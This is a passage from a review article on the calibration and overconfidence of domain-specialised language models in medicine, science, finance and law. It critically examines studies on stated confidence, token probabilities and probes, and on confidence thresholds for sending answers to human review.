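In 367 of its 368 errors in this table, UltraMedical labelled an ordinary term as jargon. The general model mostly made the opposite mistake. The two models disagreed on 565 terms, and UltraMedical labelled 563 of them as jargon.

A general bias towards answering "jargon" would produce this pattern even if UltraMedical ranked terms from ordinary to technical just as well. Computing AUROC from the difference between the two answers' logits would test this, because a constant bias doesn't change the ranking.

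UltraMedical was also more confident when it was wrong. On these errors, its chosen answer led the other by an average of 3.04 logits, compared with 1.64 for the general model. With two options, these leads correspond to probabilities of about 95 and 84 percent for the chosen answer.

However, some of UltraMedical's "errors" may be reasonable answers. All the terms came from a dataset in which experts had marked words that people with no more than a seventh-grade education would find hard. Keng and Sun relabelled a term as "not jargon" if software rated its medical meaning as close to an everyday one. These terms include "vaccination" and "elevated", which most adults know but some patients may not. If the labels define jargon too narrowly, the task overstates how inaccurate and overconfident UltraMedical is.

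### The same components with different weights

Keng and Sun then looked for the source of the difference inside the models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, along with 32 MLP blocks that process each token separately. The logits for the possible answers are a sum of what these 1,056 components contribute:

$$\text{logits} = \sum_{j} w_j\,(U \cdot C_j)$$

Here $C_j$ is the output of component $j$, $U$ converts it into a score for each answer, and every weight $w_j$ is normally 1. One can therefore measure how accurate each component would be if its output alone determined the answer.

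They ranked the components by this accuracy in each model and compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. If the models put $C$ pairs of components in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For three components with one pair reversed, it is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Keng and Sun used a version that gives more weight to components near the top of the ranking, and found 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for jargon.

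For definitions, the same four components were the most accurate in both models. Deleting the 20 most accurate components reduced either model to guessing, and deleting those identified in one model had a similar effect on the other. One attention head in layer 17 was especially important. Without it, the general model lost 6.5 points and UltraMedical lost 7.3. This is good evidence that the ability to match terms with definitions stayed in much the same components after medical training.

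The evidence is weaker for the jargon task, where the models shared none of their five most accurate components. Deleting the best components did little more damage than deleting random ones, so the ability seems to be spread widely through the network.

To test whether UltraMedical was giving its components the wrong weights, Keng and Sun learned new values of $w_j$ from separate examples and left the rest of the model unchanged:

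| Model | Definitions | Jargon |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.1% → 76.9% | 58.8% → 57.8% |
| UltraMedical | 74.1% → 74.2% | 53.1% → 56.1% |

Reweighting recovered only 3.0 of the 5.7 points lost on jargon and almost nothing on definitions, although the paper's abstract says it closes the gap with the general model. Keng and Sun do not report whether reweighting improved calibration.

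The learned weights suggest where some of the bias comes from. In UltraMedical, reweighting almost switched off two late components that favoured the answer "jargon": an attention head in layer 30 and the MLP block in layer 29. The same components kept weights of 0.39 and 0.27 in the general model. Both are among the most useful components for choosing definitions, so medical training may have strengthened them because they help with that task, even though they bias the model towards "jargon" on the other.

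A simpler repair would subtract a constant from the logit for "jargon". If that recovered as many points, the gain from reweighting would be weak evidence about these two components in particular. The method also measures only what each component adds directly to the answer. Medical training could have changed how earlier components affect later ones, and Keng and Sun acknowledge that their analysis would not detect this.

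The medical content may not have caused the overconfidence either. UltraMedical's developers trained it on 410,000 biomedical instructions and then on more than 100,000 examples of preferences between answers. Preference training often makes general models overconfident, and Wang and colleagues found that training on familiar material does too.

The general model in this comparison may also not be the one UltraMedical was built from. Keng and Sun treat the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B as the starting point, but Tsinghua C3I Lab describes UltraMedical as built on Llama-3.1-8B, which is Meta's name for the base model. If the developers started from the base model, the comparison is between two models that share a base but had different instruction training, rather than between a general model and its specialised version. Keng and Sun tried to train their own medical version to settle the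 cause, but could not produce one good enough to use.

### Scientific models, pair by pair

In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) tested more pairs. They asked 18 models to write a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 concepts, split equally across five fields from engineering to the humanities. Seven of the models were scientific, and each had a general counterpart in the test. They conclude that scientific models are "internally less confident yet linguistically more assertive".

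The internal measure is the average log-probability of the tokens in a response. For assertiveness, a separate program rated how certain the wording sounded, on a scale from 1 to 6. Another program estimated the share of factual claims supported by a survey article on the concept. In the table, the log-probabilities appear as typical token probabilities:

| General → scientific model | Token probability | Certainty of wording | Claims supported |
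|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-7B → SciTulu-7B | 85% → 80% | 4.77 → 4.82 | 0.63 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM-7B | 89% → 84% | 4.78 → 4.75 | 0.65 → 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → OpenScholar-8B | 70% → 69% | 4.79 → 4.79 | 0.65 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B → S1-Base-8B | 91% → 87% | 4.85 → 4.91 | 0.67 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → SciLitLLM-14B | 89% → 90% | 4.81 → 4.79 | 0.67 → 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B → S1-Base-32B | 86% → 90% | 4.83 → 4.85 | 0.66 → 0.61 |
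| Tulu-2-70B → SciTulu-70B | 81% → 84% | 4.79 → 4.80 | 0.66 → 0.66 |

Only SciTulu-7B and S1-Base-8B clearly fit the conclusion. Token probability fell in all four smaller pairs but rose in all three larger ones, including the 70B pair. Both SciLitLLM models used less certain wording than their general counterparts. The changes in wording were also tiny, at most 0.07 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The overall result depends partly on which models Abu Ahmad and colleagues counted as general. Their general group included two Llama-2 chat models that were not the direct parent of any scientific model tested, and both gave their own words unusually high probabilities. The models' log-probabilities average −0.154 in the general group and −0.185 in the scientific group. Excluding the two chat models lowers the general average to −0.172, which removes more than half of the difference.

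The results on factual accuracy vary less. Both SciTulu models matched their parent models on supported claims, while the four scientific models related to Qwen lost between 0.05 and 0.07. Those four had further pretraining on scientific text before instruction training, whereas the SciTulu models had only instruction training. The extra pretraining could explain the loss, but so could differences in the instruction data.

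The measure is also unreliable. It counts a true claim as unsupported if the survey article doesn't mention it. When people checked a sample of claims, their verdicts agreed with the measure barely more often than chance. A second measure, which searched the web for evidence, agreed with people somewhat better. Abu Ahmad and colleagues applied this second measure to only three pairs, and it showed OpenScholar to be more accurate than its general counterpart.

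The results were most consistent for citations. When asked for references, all seven scientific models scored lower than their general counterparts on a measure of whether the cited works exist. However, they also gave fewer references on average, and the measure penalises responses with fewer than five valid ones, so the lower scores may partly reflect shorter lists rather than models inventing references more often.

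### Token probability and confidence in an answer

SciTulu-7B's lower word probabilities don't contradict UltraMedical's overconfidence in its answers, because the two studies measured different things. Abu Ahmad and colleagues averaged over every token in a response. Most of those tokens concern phrasing, and only a few determine whether the answer is right.

Suppose a response has 20 tokens, and one of them names the diagnosis. A general model gives the diagnosis a probability of 70 percent and each of the other 19 tokens 90 percent. A medical model gives the diagnosis 95 percent and each of the others 80 percent, perhaps because it has learned more ways to phrase the same explanation. The average token probability falls from 89 to 81 percent, even though the probability of the diagnosis rises by 25 percentage points.

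Assertive wording is also distinct from token probability, since replacing "may reduce" with "reduces" makes a sentence sound more certain whatever probability the model gave the verb. A specialist model can therefore write assertively, give its exact phrasing a low probability, and be overconfident about the main point in the same response. Average token probability doesn't estimate the chance that a response is correct, so comparing it with accuracy doesn't measure calibration.

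In a small study of procurement, the effect of fine-tuning depended on the measure. Narasinh and Kondratiuk (2026), in *Stability Evaluation of Confidence Features Across Model and Data Variants*, tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on questions about purchasing and suppliers. A separate model scored the correctness of its procurement answers on a scale from 0 to 1. That score rose from 0.35 to 0.49 after fine-tuning, while Llama's average token probability fell from 0.79 to 0.55.

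After fine-tuning, the model's average rating of its own answers to general trivia questions dropped from 7.9 to 2.9 out of 10, although correctness fell only from 0.35 to 0.30. That looks like a loss of confidence, but the average entropy of its token predictions also fell, from 2.51 to 1.60, which normally indicates more confidence. Even though this is a true matched pair, whether fine-tuning made the model less confident depends on how one measures confidence.

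### Invented figures in financial summaries

In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two specialists from Mistral-7B-Instruct, so the parent model is known. They trained the first on 1,000 examples of financial writing, then trained it further on financial questions and calculations to make the second. All three models summarised 240 passages, half of which contained no absolute amounts, such as sums of money.

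| Model | Invented amounts, all passages | Source has no amounts | Source has amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 5.4% | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| Financial writing | 82.5% | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| Writing, questions and calculations | 90.8% | 90.0% | 91.7% |

The percentages are the share of summaries that a program flagged as containing an invented sum of money. The general model's true rate was probably even lower, because the program sometimes flagged amounts that the model had correctly copied from company filings.

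The fine-tuned models often inserted the same amounts into unrelated summaries. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37 percent of the first fine-tuned model's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" in half of the second's. Neither figure appeared in any of the general model's summaries.

Li and Liu argue that training on calculations made the problem worse. To check that the amount of data wasn't responsible, they trained another model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, as many as the second specialist had. It invented amounts in 64.6 percent of summaries, compared with 90.8 percent for the second specialist. But it often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented figures. The second specialist also did slightly better than the first when the source contained no amounts, so any harm from the extra training appeared only when the source contained real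 amounts to copy.

The model is probably making something like the "blind guess" that Kang and colleagues described for unfamiliar questions. If financial summaries in the training data usually contain sums of money, a model can reduce its loss by always writing one. The repeated figures suggest that the synthetic training data was also unusually uniform, so a larger and more varied dataset might do less damage.

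This experiment is strong evidence that narrow fine-tuning can remove a model's restraint. It does not show whether the models were calibrated, because Li and Liu did not measure the probability the models gave to the invented figures. If those probabilities were low, a monitor could flag the figures before anyone relied on them.

### Comparisons without a shared parent

The evidence from medical images is weaker because the models are not matched. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, asked four models 1,179 questions about medical images and had each model state its confidence. Averaged over three datasets, these were the results:

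| Model | Type | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 44.28% | 0.495 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | General | 32.70% | 0.564 |
| Molmo | General | 27.68% | 0.519 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 25.62% | 0.496 |

The paper contrasts LLaVA-Med with Molmo and suggests that medical fine-tuning may harm calibration. But different teams built those two models from different components and data. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral is a closer match for LLaVA-Med because both use a Mistral language model, and comparing those two instead reduces the difference in ECE from 16.6 to 11.6 points. The other medical model, MedVLM-R1, has the lowest ECE of all, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that medical training generally harms calibration.

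A higher ECE could also mean LLaVA-Med was less accurate rather than that it stated higher confidence. The AUROCs are all close to 0.5, so no model's stated confidence was much use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) includes two DeepSeek models with 7 billion parameters each, one general and one for coding. The coding model had the higher ECE in all six comparisons, ranging from 0.08 to 0.21, compared with 0.05 to 0.10 for the general model. This is only weak evidence that training on code affected calibration, because the coding model may not have been built from the general one.

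Other unmatched comparisons favour specialists. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) reports that medical models were better calibrated than general ones on simple medical judgements, although one of them, Meditron-7B, was overconfident at medium confidence. The general models came from other families or later generations, so the medical training may not explain the difference.

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found no consistent advantage for either specialist or general models. They tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions, including two biomedical models derived from Llama 3. The general Llama models they tested were versions 3.1 to 3.3, which are close to the biomedical models' base but not identical to it. Calibration also varied with medical specialty and question type, so comparing the same two models on cardiology and on paediatrics could give different results.

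In law, *Parameter-Efficient Legal Domain Adaptation* (2022) found that legal models were better calibrated than general ones on well-formulated questions from a legal forum. Those were small, older models that classified questions instead of writing answers. No recent study appears to have measured calibration in both a large legal model and its parent. Thomson would be a good candidate, because its parent is public and its developers already tested it at each stage of training. Adding calibration to those tests would show whether it changed and at which stage.

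MedGemma-27B, whose ECE improved slightly, remains the closest thing to a matched pair in which specialisation improved calibration. Training aimed directly at calibration can improve it more. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), teaching GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence improved calibration on medical and legal questions that were not part of its training.

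## Stated confidence and its use in professional work

Doctors and lawyers who use a language model see its stated confidence, which is the certainty it expresses in words ("probably") or as a number ("90 percent"). They rarely see its token probabilities or hidden states. Without special training, the numbers are usually too high, and some models give nearly the same number whether they are right or wrong. Training can improve the numbers considerably, but most studies of professional questions have tested only general models.

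### A number the model writes

When a model states "90 percent" confidence, it produces that number by predicting tokens, as with any other text. The number may not match the probability the model gave its answer, or the reading of a probe on its hidden states.

*Not One Belief* (2026) describes two earlier findings that suggest stated confidence partly measures something other than the chance that an answer is right. Kumaran had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later choose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness, while recalibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. Miao and Ungar found that the direction behind stated confidence in a model's hidden states is nearly perpendicular to the direction a linear probe uses to predict accuracy. Kumaran's result is the stronger evidence, because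 perpendicular directions can still give similar scores when hidden states vary much more along some directions than others.

Rescaling can correct some of the error in stated confidence. In four models tested in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for recalibrated token probabilities. Replacing each stated value with the model's accuracy on separate questions where it had stated the same level of confidence reduced the error to between 0.005 and 0.032.

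Relabelling confidence scores can't help when right and wrong answers get the same score. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026) tested three general models from 2024 on finding fractures in 2,298 X-ray images of children's wrists. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4 percent of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence averaged 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong.

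### Teaching a model to rate its answers

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini, a general model, to state its confidence more accurately. They sampled ten answers to each training question and counted how many matched the most common one. For the target confidence, they used how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, plus a little random noise. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, answers with eight matches out of ten might be correct only 35 percent of the time, so the model would learn to state a confidence of about 0.35.

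Converting agreement to accuracy matters a lot. Training the model to report its raw agreement instead gave an ECE of 0.23 to 0.40 on new questions from the training sets, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the full method, though AUROC hardly differed. A model can therefore learn to report its consistency accurately and still be badly overconfident, because it often gives the same wrong answer every time.

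They also trained versions of the model to compare two questions and pick the one it was more likely to answer correctly. The table shows how well each version rated single answers on a medical set, MetaMedQA, and a legal one, LegalBench:

| Training | Medical AUROC | Medical ECE | Legal AUROC | Legal ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Rating one answer | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
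| Comparing two questions | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Training on ratings improved both measures in each profession, and training on both tasks improved them further. Accuracy stayed about the same, so better answers don't explain the higher AUROCs. The new question sets cover some familiar subjects, since MMLU-Pro also includes questions on health and law. The legal AUROC of 0.66 is still closer to chance (0.5) than to perfect separation (1.0).

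Training on comparisons alone did not improve the ratings. Whether training on ratings improved the comparisons depends on how they are scored. On pairs where the model got exactly one question right, training on ratings raised the share of pairs in which it picked that question from 66 to 74 percent in medicine and from 70 to 74 percent in law. The share fell from 47 to 44 percent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the overall change was indistinguishable from zero. When Steyvers and colleagues instead counted a pick as correct if that question had the more consistent answers, performance fell slightly. They conclude that the model learns rating and comparing as separate routines rather than as two uses of one uncertainty signal.

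Joint training on ratings and comparisons made GPT-4.1-mini better at both. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it improved the ratings but made comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone did. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that gives good ratings will also decide well which of two cases to send to an expert.

TruthfulQA was an exception for calibration too. After the model was trained on ratings, its ECE on TruthfulQA rose from 0.10 to 0.18, although AUROC improved. The researchers had removed many training questions on which all ten answers agreed, which left an unusually hard set, so the model may have learned to state too little confidence on easier questions.

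Neither model in the study was specialised for a profession. It is unknown whether the skill would survive fine-tuning on medical or legal answers, which normally contain no confidence statements.

### Medical images

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained the stated confidence of two models, the already specialised MedGemma-4B and the general Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct. They took 4,000 multiple-choice questions about medical images and made four versions of each by combining either the real image or a black one with either the original wrong options or replacements. For each version, they sampled ten answers to estimate the model's chance $p$ of being right. Training then rewarded the model for lowering its confidence when losing the image lowered its accuracy.

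Two other parts of the training objective act on the stated confidence $c$ directly. One pulls it towards $p$, and the other pulls it towards 0.5 to prevent extreme values:

$$\lambda\,(c - p)^2 + (1 - \lambda)\,(c - 0.5)^2$$

The lowest value is at $c = \lambda p + (1-\lambda) \times 0.5$. Senoglu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 for MedGemma, so these two parts alone would give a confidence of 0.6 on a question the model always gets right and 0.4 on one it always gets wrong.

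These are MedGemma's results before and after training:

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (trained on) | 70.5% → 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% → 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% → 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

On OmniMedVQA, the model became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones but slightly worse calibrated. A rival method that varies the prompt had the opposite result, with an ECE of 0.050 and an AUROC of 0.693. Senoglu and colleagues explain that it got its low ECE by keeping most confidences close to the average accuracy.

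This trade-off doesn't seem inevitable. After training, MedGemma's average confidence was 0.72 on right answers and 0.32 on wrong ones. Its overall average was about 0.64, but 80.5 percent of its answers were right, so the model had become underconfident, as expected from the pull towards 0.5. Relabelling its scores should therefore reduce the ECE.

The failure on MedXpertQA is more basic, because the models probably knew almost none of the answers. Their accuracy was about 20 to 24 percent, and random guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. That left little for any confidence score to separate, and every method had an AUROC close to 0.5 in both models. Training taught MedGemma to state low confidence on this set. In a simulation that showed doctors only answers with a confidence of at least 6 out of 10, wrong recommendations fell from 76 to 25 per 100 patients. But with an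 AUROC of 0.514, each remaining recommendation was about as likely to be wrong as before.

Another approach is to have a model score the possible answers instead of writing its confidence. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) fine-tuned the same medical model in two ways. One version wrote its answers as text, and the other had an added component that gave a probability for every possible answer. The two were similarly accurate on most tasks, but expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.13 and 0.42 for the text version and between 0.01 and 0.09 for the scoring version. The comparison somewhat favours the scoring version, because it learned from 155,729 separate decisions while the text version learned from 23,558 written answers. Tang and Chen also had to reconstruct the text version's probabilities, because it was never trained to report any.

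### General models on clinical questions

The largest recent models are much better calibrated on exam questions than these small ones. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six general models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, at 90.4 percent, but fifth in calibration.

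Averaged over the models, ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A hospital that checked only the overall figure would miss that difference. Some of the difference may be noise, since even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error on 100 questions. Boie and colleagues also say that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong, but an underconfident model can have the same ECE and make very few confident errors.

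Token probabilities, where the user can get them, may be a better signal than stated confidence. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), Bentegeac and colleagues compared the two in general models using the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Token probability had the lower, and so better, score in every model, but for GPT-4o the scores were close, at 0.09 against 0.10. Small models benefited more. Phi-3-Mini's calibration error was over 40 percent.

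For models that don't reveal token probabilities, a hospital can ask the same question repeatedly. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four general models 94 cases, 20 times each. For each possible diagnosis, they multiplied the share of runs that chose it by the average confidence in those runs, and took the highest result as the score. If 12 of the 20 runs choose a diagnosis with an average confidence of 80 percent, it scores 48. These are the AUROCs:

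| Model | Stated confidence, first run | Share of runs that agree | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Agreement across repeated runs was far more informative than stated confidence for Gemini, but not for Claude or GPT-4o. With only 94 cases, most of these differences are within the margin of error. The combined score was also designed after seeing the data. Repetition is slow, with GPT-5 taking about 71 seconds for one run and 29 minutes for 20. Han and colleagues tested no specialised radiology models, which they note are not yet widely available.

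### Legal questions

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave 60 problems in Indian contract law to three general consumer systems and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT was wrong with a confidence of 9 or more in 4 cases, Perplexity in 9 and Meta AI in 19. All three did worse on ten cases about specific performance, where a 2018 amendment had changed the law. The prompt required the systems to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised their confidence.

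Legal research is often harder, because the right authority may not be among the candidates. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with 5,314 questions from CaseHOLD, in which a model reads part of a judgment and chooses what a cited case decided. Demir removed the correct answer from 1,670 questions and added the option "none of these" to all of them. Six general models still chose a wrong answer on 38 to 86 percent of the altered questions.

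Demir also fine-tuned the general model Qwen3-8B on 10,000 such questions, making it a very narrow legal specialist. The ECE of its option probabilities fell from 0.504 to 0.023, and its accuracy rose from 44 to 75 percent. But it chose a wrong answer on 38 percent of the questions that had no right one, up from 22 percent. The general model had done better on those only because it answered "none of these" to most questions, whether or not they had a right answer. A model can therefore have an excellent ECE and still frequently make the type of error lawyers most want to avoid.

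### Letting confident answers skip review

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases and lets a model's answers skip human review when their stated confidence is above 90 percent. At first, 600 answers skip review and 95 percent of them are right, so 30 errors get through. The hospital then fine-tunes the model, which becomes more confident. Now 850 answers skip review and 88 percent of them are right, so 102 errors get through.

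| | First version | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that skip review | 600 | 850 |
| Accuracy of those cases | 95% | 88% |
| Errors that get through | 30 | 102 |
| Cases left to review | 400 | 150 |

The model's overall accuracy need not have changed. If both versions get 850 of the 1,000 cases right, each makes 150 errors, but reviewers see 120 of them with the first version and only 48 with the second. If the original 600 cases still pass with the same 30 errors, 72 of the 250 newly passed answers are wrong, which is more than a quarter. The change could easily look like progress because the review workload has fallen by almost two thirds.

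The exact wording of the rule can matter as much as the threshold. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that general models tend to round their confidence to the nearest 5 percent, so many cases share the same value. With the wrist X-rays, accepting only answers with confidence above 90 percent would have sent nearly all of Gemini's answers to review, while accepting those at 90 percent or above would have sent none.

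Fine-tuning can also change how a model writes its confidence. When Senoglu and colleagues removed the part of their method that keeps the model's text close to the original, 22 percent of Qwen2-VL's outputs no longer used the required scale, which ends at 9. Some gave fractions or numbers up to 100. Software expecting the required scale would read "70" as very high confidence and let every such case through.

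A system can let through fewer unreviewed errors by sending more cases to review, as well as by better estimating its confidence. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), from the legal AI company JudicialMind, describes a system that predicts case outcomes and decides which predictions need human review. Tuning the system raised the accuracy of the predictions that skipped review from 85.9 to 96.8 percent and cut unreviewed errors from 3.8 to 0.5 percent. The confidence signal improved, but if the error figures are shares of all cases, the share of cases that skipped review also fell from about 27 to 16 percent, which left lawyers with more cases to read.

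The best threshold depends on how serious errors are. Demir scores a system by $k$ times its wrong citations plus its unnecessary reviews, where $k$ is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review, so lower scores are better. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone produced 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 unnecessary reviews per 100 questions. Accepting its answer only when a second model agreed changed these to 9.4 and 12.7. This barely changed the score at $k = 1$, from 21.4 to 22.1, but improved it from 95.0 to 59.7 at $k = 5$. The second model cost very little to run and returned a probability for each option instead of writing text.

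### A probe in place of the stated number

A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could use a probe on the hidden states to decide which answers to review. Users of most commercial models can't do this because the providers don't expose hidden states.

Probes look promising on general questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer in two families of reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. On four sets of factual questions, the probes were far better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar results from Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik.

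The first of these studies also replaced the confidence in the model's own responses with the probe's score and fine-tuned the model on the result. The model then stated well-calibrated confidence scores itself, so users no longer needed access to hidden states. But neither the probe nor the retrained model could detect errors that the model makes consistently. Asking the question repeatedly would miss these errors too, including any outdated treatment that the model has learned thoroughly.

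Conversation can also change a probe's reading. In *Not One Belief*, the reading of a fixed probe on Qwen2.5-7B moved with whichever answer the model kept during a dialogue. If a user talks the model into a wrong answer, the probe might then rate that answer as correct.

After each fine-tuning, the hospital would need a few hundred labelled cases from its own work that the model had not seen in training. It would mark which ones the new model answered correctly, then run the old probe on all of them. If the AUROC held steady but too many or too few cases passed, the hospital would only need to refit the scale. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found this kind of shift when it applied its probe to mathematics problems, where the ranking transferred but the probabilities didn't. If the AUROC had fallen, the hospital would have to train a new probe.

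The probe must also improve on simpler signals enough to justify the extra work. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* compares its medical probe with three signals that need no hidden states: the spread of the token probabilities, how often repeated answers agree, and the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. A hospital should make the same comparison on its own cases, separately for each specialty, so that the probe can't score well merely by detecting which department a question comes from.

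Finally, the hospital has to count the errors among the cases that would skip review. With 200 cases, an observed accuracy of 95 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is small enough to notice a fall to 88 percent. With 50 cases the margin is about 6 points, and the fall could go unnoticed. Tracking the share of cases that would skip review requires no labels, so the hospital could see a jump from 60 to 85 percent on the first day.
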